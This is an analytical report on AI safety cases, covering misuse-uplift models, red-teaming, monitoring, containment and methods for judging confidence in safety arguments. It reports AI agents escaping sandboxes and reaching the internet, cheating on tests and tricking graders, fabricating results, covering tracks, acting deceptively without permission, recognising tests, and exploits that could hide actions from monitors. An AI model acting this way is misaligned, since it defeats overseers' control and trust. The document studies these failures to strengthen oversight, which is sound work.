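Suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Half keep at it for one month, 30% for three months and 20% for six, so the average is 2.6 months. Each month invested adds 0.5% to the chance of success without AI, or 2% with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards double the time needed, which reduces the 2% to 1%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

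Without AI, we would expect 10 × 2.6 × 0.005 = 0.13 successes a year, or about one every eight years.

| Situation | Success per month invested | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 0.13 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 1% | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The safeguards cut total risk by 50%, from 0.52 to 0.26, and uplift by 67%, from 0.39 to 0.13. An effectiveness figure therefore can't be interpreted unless the developer states whether it refers to total risk or uplift.

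The choice of baseline can determine whether the developer may release the model. If each success did $1 billion of damage, expected damage with the safeguarded assistant would be $260 million a year, of which $130 million would be uplift. A limit of $200 million would allow release if it applied to uplift, but not if it applied to total risk.

Expert forecasts show the same gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with mitigations. On these medians, the mitigations cut total risk by 68% and the risk added by AI by about 90%. The mitigations included a legal requirement for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders,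 so an AI developer could not claim the whole reduction.

Because the model subtracts the risk without AI, a high estimate of that risk makes the assistant look safer. If the specialists had estimated the chance of success without AI at 1% a month instead of 0.5%, the uplift in the example would have been zero. A conservative analyst would therefore choose a low estimate for this baseline and high estimates for the other inputs.

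Clymer and colleagues describe the baseline in one place as a world without this particular assistant and in another as a world with no AI assistant. The difference matters because an attacker refused by one model can move to another, as FAR.AI warns in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If a rival's poorly protected model already gave novices a 1% chance of success per month, the assistant in the example would add nothing under the first baseline. Several careless developers could each claim zero uplift by pointing to the others, so a reviewer should ask for total risk as well.

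The estimate also depends heavily on a few persistent people. The 20% who keep trying for six months account for 46% of expected successes. If they kept trying for a year, expected successes with the safeguarded assistant would rise from 0.26 to 0.38.

Average evasion time can mislead too. Suppose the safeguards triple the time needed for half the attackers and don't delay the other half. The average time still doubles, but expected successes rise to about 0.35 because the attackers who aren't delayed are much more likely to succeed.

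### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

| Assumption | Likely effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Too low if there is a faster route |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | Too low if AI attracts attackers, too high if safeguards deter them |
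| Attempts are independent | Too low if attackers share jailbreaks |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Too low if AI also increases the damage |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards | Too low if they can avoid well-guarded questions |
| Novices benefit from only a fixed number of requests per day | Depends on how the analyst uses the number |

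None of the six is reliably conservative as it stands, so the analyst has to compensate through the model's inputs, which can be harder than it sounds.

AI assistance could increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models lone attackers who engineer viruses. He assumes that AI coaching in lab work and planning would double the share of capable science graduates who try, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. If the safeguarded assistant in the worked example doubled the number of attempts to 20, there would be 0.52 expected successes, compared with 0.13 from ten attempts without AI. The uplift would be 0.39, three times the original estimate. The model needs separate numbers of attempts with and without AI, because setting *a* to 20 throughout would also double the baseline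 and give an uplift of only 0.26.

AI may also increase the damage per attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and divides the change in risk among the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per attack. No single factor dominated across the nine models. Most of the estimates came from language models used in place of experts, and the authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any cyber risk model that assumes AI only saves attackers time.

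Whether attempts are independent doesn't affect the expected number of successes, as long as the probability assigned to each attempt is right. But one attacker's jailbreak can raise other attackers' chances of success. If someone published a universal jailbreak and the developer could not fix it, expected successes would rise towards the unprotected level of 0.52.

The assumption that novices keep making the same requests can also make the estimated uplift negative, as if the assistant prevented attacks. If safeguards made an attempt take five times as long, the formula would put success at 0.4% a month, below the 0.5% without AI. In reality, a frustrated novice would go back to textbooks and search engines. An analyst should therefore not let the uplift estimate fall below zero without separate evidence that the assistant reduces risk.

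Clymer and colleagues recommend setting *Q*, the number of useful requests per day, at an upper bound to be conservative. This works for patching, because testers then get more use out of each jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But in the equation that shifts the success curve, a high *Q* makes the safeguards look better, because it implies that a novice has to get more requests past them to make the same progress. If evasion time is proportional to the number of requests, and a novice needs only a third as many as the analyst assumed, the safeguards in the worked example would lengthen an attempt by a third instead of doubling it. The uplift would then be 0.26, twice the original estimate.

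### Whether the evaluation is conservative

To treat the estimate as an upper bound, the developer has to argue that each step errs towards overstating the risk. Clymer and colleagues divide this argument into seven claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert assessment |
| The tested safeguards are a conservative proxy for those in use | Only patching differs, and experts judge the difference to be conservative |
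| Red-team members are abler than novice attackers | How the developer hires, pays and equips them |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Arguments that deception or tampering is implausible |
| The estimated time cost of bans is conservative | A second red team, with expert adjustments for illegal methods |
| The uplift model's assumptions and inputs are conservative | Expert assessment |
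| The model also bounds the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert assessment |

Expert assessment is part of the evidence for five of the seven claims, and the only evidence for three of those five. The authors do not say how a reviewer should check the experts' assessments.

There is some evidence on how well experts make such estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

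| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The respondents overestimated success with AI, which is a conservative mistake, but they also overestimated success without it, which is not conservative in an uplift model. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although a developer might well choose virologists to make these estimates.

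The result is uncertain because the percentages correspond to only about five people in one group and four in the other. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level. Basing *p₁* on those tests would give a much steeper curve than basing it on the laboratory trial.

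The claim about the red team has more concrete support. The hypothetical developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than their peers. It also avoids testers who own shares in the company, because they might prefer the model to pass. An unskilled novice can use a jailbreak that someone else publishes or sells, so the red team may also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them.

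Automation makes this claim harder to support. In October 2026 Anthropic reported comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties for its biological weapons classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human entry on all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A novice probably doesn't have such a system, but anyone who did would be far faster than the human testers.

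### Uncertain inputs, false alarms and fast harms

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally more helpful than no model. Righetti's estimates show how large the uncertainty can be. If AI coached lone attackers in lab work and planning, with no further mitigations, he would expect 14,000 deaths a year, and his 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250.

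The hypothetical developer has an assumed numerical risk threshold, so it knows what result it needs. Real developers may not have one. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target for how robust its safeguards should be.

Conservative inputs protect against underestimating the risk, but their effects compound. Doubling each of five factors that multiply together raises the estimate 32-fold. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A developer that has seen several false alarms may be slower to act on a real one.

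The method works less well when there are many routes to harm, because it is hard to write requests that represent them all. For malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If people cannot jailbreak the model for those tasks, they probably cannot jailbreak it for more obviously dangerous ones.

Fast attacks are a more serious problem. In the example case, the developer has a month to respond to a new jailbreak, which may be acceptable if an attacker needs several months to build a weapon. But some cyberattacks could be over in a day. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration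 error made the attack easier, so the test does not show how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

An attack that took 15 hours would not count as an attempt under the two-week definition, so the uplift model would leave it out. Shortening the definition would bring it into the estimate, but the developer would still have no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms to future work. For such harms, a developer would need evidence that the safeguards prevent the first successful attack, because a patch the next day would be too late.

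## How developers argue for monitoring, containment and alignment training

A red team can stand in for people who misuse a model, but a stand-in is harder to find when the danger is the model's own conduct, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment to get a better score. Developers use three kinds of mitigation against such conduct. Alignment training makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, containment limits what the model can reach, and monitoring should catch bad behaviour early enough for someone to stop it.

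Alignment training, containment and monitoring all affect residual risk. In a hypothetical example, a company runs its agents a million times a year and, after alignment training, one run in 10,000 includes a serious attempt to do something forbidden, which makes 100 attempts a year. If containment blocks 95% of them, five get through, and if monitoring catches 80% of those in time, one does harm. A safety case needs a figure, or at least a bound, for each of the three, and a reason to think that they will not fail together.

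### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested OpenAI's assumption that isolation controls would keep several models off the internet while it evaluated their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

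OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results.

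The agents ran in 1,200 separate sandboxes but shared infrastructure, so a weakness there could help all of them at once, an example of common-cause failure. OpenAI was also running the models with reduced safeguards, so more depended on the sandboxes. Reducing the safeguards was probably hard to avoid, since a test of hacking ability is not much use if the model refuses to hack.

Monitoring might have caught the agents if it had been running. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. If both statements are right, OpenAI had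 guardrails that could detect this behaviour but misjudged where they were needed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. A safety case that assumes monitoring works therefore has to cover both the software that produces warnings and the people who receive them.

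One escape disproves the claim that a sandbox will hold, but it isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI would also need to know how many comparable agents had a reason and an opportunity to escape, and how many of those escaped unnoticed.

The outside investigation has limits too. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, although METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity had lasted two months. METR used AI models to analyse the records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described their analysis as "very credulous" because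 the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the models. This is worrying for monitoring in general, because developers also use AI models to judge whether other models' reasoning is suspicious.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines asking companies to write a structured safety argument before they begin frontier reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the results, and the model learns to do more of what scores well. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this stage, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Their technical recommendations fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring.

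The main advice for alignment training is to avoid rewarding "reward hacks", ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI suggests that people and AI agents check the training data, and that graders penalise models for trying to exploit their test environment. This makes sense after an incident in which agents cheated on a test. But cleaning the data does not show how often the trained model will misbehave, so the developer still has to test it.

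A model that can tell when it is being tested can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of all tests, and the developer will underestimate its rate of misbehaviour by a factor of ten. OpenAI therefore recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run.

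Even without deception, tests can miss failures that appear in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the failures, began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

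Good alignment results for one model are also weak evidence about its successor. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. This is some evidence that its alignment tests can influence a decision, evidence that would be missing if every model passed.

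Alignment training can also weaken monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. If an automated grader penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning. A developer who ignored this advice might get better alignment scores but a less effective monitor, and would be wrong to claim the better scores without accounting for the weaker monitor.

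For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. It also recommends attacking every service the model could access and storing records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

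Using the strongest models as attackers helps sandbox tests keep up with the models the sandbox has to contain. Even so, if 300 independent escape attempts all failed, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate about 12 out of 1,200 agents would escape. A misaligned model might also deliberately hold back when asked to find holes in its own sandbox.

The guidelines call for a live monitoring system with high recall, which is the share of real cases that a detector catches. A safety case needs this figure to show how effective the monitoring is, but "high" could mean 80% or 99.9%. In the invented example above, there would be one harmful run a year at 80% recall and one every 200 years at 99.9%.

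The operational part of the guidelines includes dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and that each should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of a training run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for instance into the training data for another model.

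An individual veto is useful when nobody can calculate the risk, because a manager who finds the argument weak doesn't have to persuade the others. But vetoes work only if someone notices the weakness, and managers who all read the same document may all miss the same thing. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. He also wants blocked attempts to count as misalignment incidents. A developer that records only successful attempts can't work out what share its safeguards stop.

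OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves from training to wider use. During training, OpenAI is less certain that the model is aligned, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. When employees and then customers get the model, the model has access to more systems, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in those surrounding systems. This is reasonable, but a company then needs the most evidence of alignment just as it relaxes containment. Good behaviour inside a tight sandbox is only partial evidence of how the model will behave with access to company messages, code and the internet.

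### What OpenAI's numbers measure

OpenAI has published several figures about its monitoring, nearly all about speed and cost. Its August 2026 post describes a multi-stage system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine what the model did, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events. In serious cases the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

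The other figures come mainly from news reports. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control for stopping research models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives response times for a breach on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS (the system that looks up internet addresses) to reach the live internet. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives an outside estimate of coverage.

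| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Target for issuing an alert once the monitoring system has surfaced something suspicious |
| 30 minutes | Time that staff have to establish a false alarm before they should pause the activity |
| 35 seconds | Time within which OpenAI can stop a research model's output after a stop command |
| 15 minutes, then 3 minutes | Time taken to flag the September breach, then for a person to start reviewing the alert |
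| About 20% | Computing cost of monitoring, as a share of the computing for the model use it covers |
| About 75–94% | Share of certain internal agent traffic that was eligible for monitoring in July 2026 |

None of these figures measures the share of bad behaviour that the system catches. The first 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring system has flagged something, so a system could meet its alert target every time and still miss half of all escapes. The 20% overhead shows that OpenAI devotes a lot of resources to monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitoring is accurate.

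Speed matters because a late alert may be useless. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken another 30 minutes to pause the agents, they would have had plenty of time. A total response time of one hour would also have been fast enough to interrupt the 15-hour network takeover in AISI's test, but not an attack that was over in 20 minutes.

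The replay is weaker evidence about how much the system catches. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, so it was testing the system on a case it had already studied, and the agents in the recording could not react to the new monitoring. The September breach is better evidence because the system flagged a real event while the training run was still under way. Still, if we count both as independent successes, two catches and no misses are compatible at 95% confidence with a system that misses as many as 78% of escapes. Even this estimate is generous, because the count could not include escapes that nobody noticed.

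A developer could better estimate a monitor's miss rate by instructing a model to attempt forbidden actions in many different ways, mixing those runs with ordinary ones and counting how many of each the monitor flags. If it flagged all of 300 varied and independent attempts, the developer could claim a miss rate below 1% for attempts of that kind. The share of ordinary runs flagged would give the false alarm rate. A model acting on instructions may misbehave more obviously than one hiding its intentions, so the developer would also need to ask the attacking model to avoid detection.

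In a pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. If the monitor caught 99% of the bad behaviour in the eligible traffic, it would have caught 74% to 93% of all bad behaviour, assuming that behaviour was spread evenly over the traffic. That assumption is generous, because an agent that knew which activity went unmonitored could choose to misbehave there.

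The reviewers also found ways an agent might have avoided monitoring. One exploit could have hidden hundreds of the agent's recent actions, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the reviewers have not verified this, and that they assessed the system as of 21 July or earlier, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The coverage figure is therefore out of date, and coverage is probably higher now. It is still the only figure in the table that bears directly on how much misbehaviour the monitoring could catch.

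Monitoring may soon help determine how capable AI systems are allowed to become. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI capability until developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Besides other tests, OpenAI suggests tracking perplexity, which shows how well a model can guess what comes next in a text. Perplexity could help show when a model has become more capable, but a regulator would still have to decide what share of misbehaviour monitoring must catch to count as reliable.

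### Google DeepMind's assumption about oversight

Google DeepMind argues in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances, according to DeepMind. DeepMind then uses evaluations to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

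DeepMind's inability argument relies on an estimate of how well safeguards work, which inability arguments are supposed to avoid. DeepMind sets the threshold at top human-level stealth because, it says, ordinary oversight of employees has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. If ordinary oversight in fact stopped only clumsy saboteurs, a model with average stealth could be dangerous, and passing DeepMind's stealth tests would not show that it was safe.

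*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines this premise. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind had labelled its support for the premise as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence, only a short paragraph about human employees. They concluded that the premise was better understood as an "intuitive analogy" than as a claim with substantial evidence.

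They also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change without needing to hide it, and the usual checks failed to stop it.

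CrowdStrike is the stronger example. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both cases were accidents. Sabotage might be easier to catch than a careless mistake if the change looked suspicious, or harder if it was well disguised. The examples show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, but such oversight may well prevent it nearly every time at a company whose staff make a great many changes every day.

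But the weaker claim would not rescue the argument unless the human record also applied to AI. Suppose that a company's checks stop 99% of harmful changes and that its employees attempt five a year. One would get through every 20 years, and the company might reasonably consider its oversight adequate. If copies of a misaligned model attempted 500 a year, five would get through every year, even though the checks were exactly as effective as before. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

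The reviewers also give reasons to expect the checks to be less effective. AI systems work faster than people and may produce more than anyone can review. Their failures are also more correlated than those of separate employees, so a check that misses a bad change from one copy of a model may miss it from every copy. Human reviewers may trust the model too much, tire of alerts, run out of time or be persuaded by its output.

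DeepMind also did not say what the oversight involved. Its case covers "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Checks that work for a small research group might be useless if the model could make changes to Android or Google Cloud. The case also did not clearly describe the system, for example whether it included tools or long-term memory.

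The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth and situational awareness was somewhat better. The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support for narrow claims about what the model did on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter, which are that it would lack these abilities in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers decided against publishing numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence because these would have been highly subjective.

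Some of the reviewers' criticisms deserve less weight than others. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for one. Several complaints are about whether the argument followed the rules of a method that one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. But the lack of evidence for the oversight premise is a problem under any method. DeepMind deserves credit for stating the premise and publishing the case, without which the reviewers could not have found the gap.

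### Outside access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic assesses the danger from its own models in risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed. The DeepMind reviewers describe METR's work as the closest to their own, except that they had only limited contact with the developer. Contact matters for claims about monitoring because an outsider can assess the logic of a published argument, but only someone with access to company systems can check which agents the monitor covers or whether staff respond to its alerts.

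Anthropic has since extended METR's access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in October 2026 the company agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to hardware, office space, internal tools and systems. Employees should share information with them, except in categories that Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs). This exception could become important because a new architecture might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

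Anthropic has a problem similar to OpenAI's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that, according to METR, Anthropic has reported incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. In May 2026 METR published a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from sandboxes, fabricating results and trying to cover their tracks. These incidents show that the problem affects more than one developer, but counting them does not give a failure rate, and neither does a single escape. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

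OpenAI is also giving more outsiders access, with restrictions. For the pilot review of its monitoring, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers cannot tell how much the missing details would change their view of the system.

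In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine alignment and safeguards and complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The publication terms do seem better than in the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

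Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

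The last claim affects how strong the two before it are as evidence. Suppose OpenAI finds no attempts at subversion in its records of internal use. If its monitors would detect 95% of attempts, finding none is good evidence that attempts are rare. If they would detect only 5%, there would be a 36% chance of missing every attempt even if there had been 20.

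## How uncertainty enters the argument

Developers rarely know exactly what share of subversion attempts their monitors would detect, and most other effectiveness figures are similarly uncertain. Anyone who relies on such a figure needs to know how wrong it could be and how likely the reasoning behind it is to be mistaken.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a developer claims that its classifier misses 1% of misuse attempts. Even if this is right, nobody can predict whether a particular attempt will get through. The true rate could also be 0.3% or 3%, because the estimate comes from a limited number of tests. Finally, the argument might be unsound. For instance, if the testers attacked a different version of the classifier from the one customers use, the test results would be almost irrelevant to the true rate.

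Engineers call chance in the world aleatoric uncertainty and gaps in our knowledge epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) illustrate the first with the number of sensors that fail during a mission, and the second with doubt about whether the evidence is conclusive. More testing narrows the range around an estimate such as 1%, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the tests share.

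*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in an argument to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster who predicts sunshine has been wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the next such prediction. Forecasters can build this record because they find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. AI developers have no comparable record, because they have written few safety cases and a bad one may not lead to any visible harm for years.

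### What a 5% doubt does to a strong claim

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for including doubt about the argument. If *P* is the probability that the argument is right, then

*overall risk = P × risk if the argument is right + (1 − P) × risk if it is wrong*

Suppose that a safety case claims a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the probability of failure would be 1 in 10. The overall figure is

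*0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005*

This is about one failure in 200, some fifty times the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Overall probability of failure | Multiple of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.0051 | 51 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 201 |

If the developer did enough extra testing to lower the claimed probability of failure to 1 in 100,000, the overall probability of failure would fall by less than 2%. Halving the probability that the main argument is wrong would nearly halve the overall probability. The developer could also add a backup that would still work if the main argument were wrong. If the backup reduced the probability of failure in that case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the overall probability would be about 0.0006. Nuclear safety uses claim limits and diverse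 backup systems for the same reason.

A modest claim of effectiveness is less sensitive to doubt about the argument behind it. In the earlier example, expected harm was $20 million a year without safeguards, and the maximum tolerable harm was $1 million. Suppose the developer claims 99% effectiveness, but the safeguards would be only 50% effective if its argument were wrong. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 3.5% of attempts that would otherwise succeed get through, and expected harm is $690,000 a year, which is acceptable. If the chance is 10%, expected harm is $1.18 million, which exceeds the limit.

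### Validity and soundness

Reviewers can choose a sensible value for *P* in the formula only after examining the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a method for this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing conventional safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They want "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the decision. They assess a case by its logic, its probabilities, how well it withstands criticism, and the risks that remain (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024).

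Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of the template that Goemans and colleagues wrote for cyberattacks. The template is for an inability argument, but this part depends on a mitigation, in which the developer notices any use of the model for a new type of cyberattack and takes the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues support this with three claims: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer shuts the model off within one day after that.

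One, five and one add up to seven, but the conclusion doesn't follow yet because staff might wait a week between steps. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a "side-claim" that the steps follow one another without delay. This makes the argument valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Stating the side-claim also gives a reviewer something specific to challenge.

A valid argument can still have false premises. In Assurance 2.0, an argument is sound only if it is valid and has strong enough evidence for each premise. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence partly by how much it changes a reviewer's belief, because a claim that seemed 90% likely before a worthless test may still look convincing after it.

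Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier is strong enough to withstand skilled attackers. If a strong classifier would pass a fixed set of test prompts 99% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time, a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 55%. If a strong classifier would survive a long attack by experts 90% of the time and a weak one only 10% of the time, surviving the attack should raise that confidence from 50% to 90%. Further evidence helps most when the earlier evidence gave little reason to expect it, so passing the fixed test again would add almost nothing.

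Barrett and colleagues point out that the method leaves users to decide how strong the evidence must be. Two reviewers could therefore follow it correctly and disagree about whether the same case is sound.

### The search for defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A **rebutting** defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a universal jailbreak for a system that supposedly has none.
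- An **undermining** defeater attacks the quality of the evidence, for instance by pointing out that the red team spent only one evening on the test.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The test may have been perfectly good, but if all the testers were novices, it doesn't show how the system would fare against experts.

There are two defeaters for the seven-day claim. Some past cyberattacks of new kinds went undetected for many weeks, which is hard to reconcile with detection in one day. Managers under pressure might also keep a model online, so a successful shutdown drill may not show what they would do in a real emergency. The developer could address the second problem by giving an independent authority control over the shutdown.

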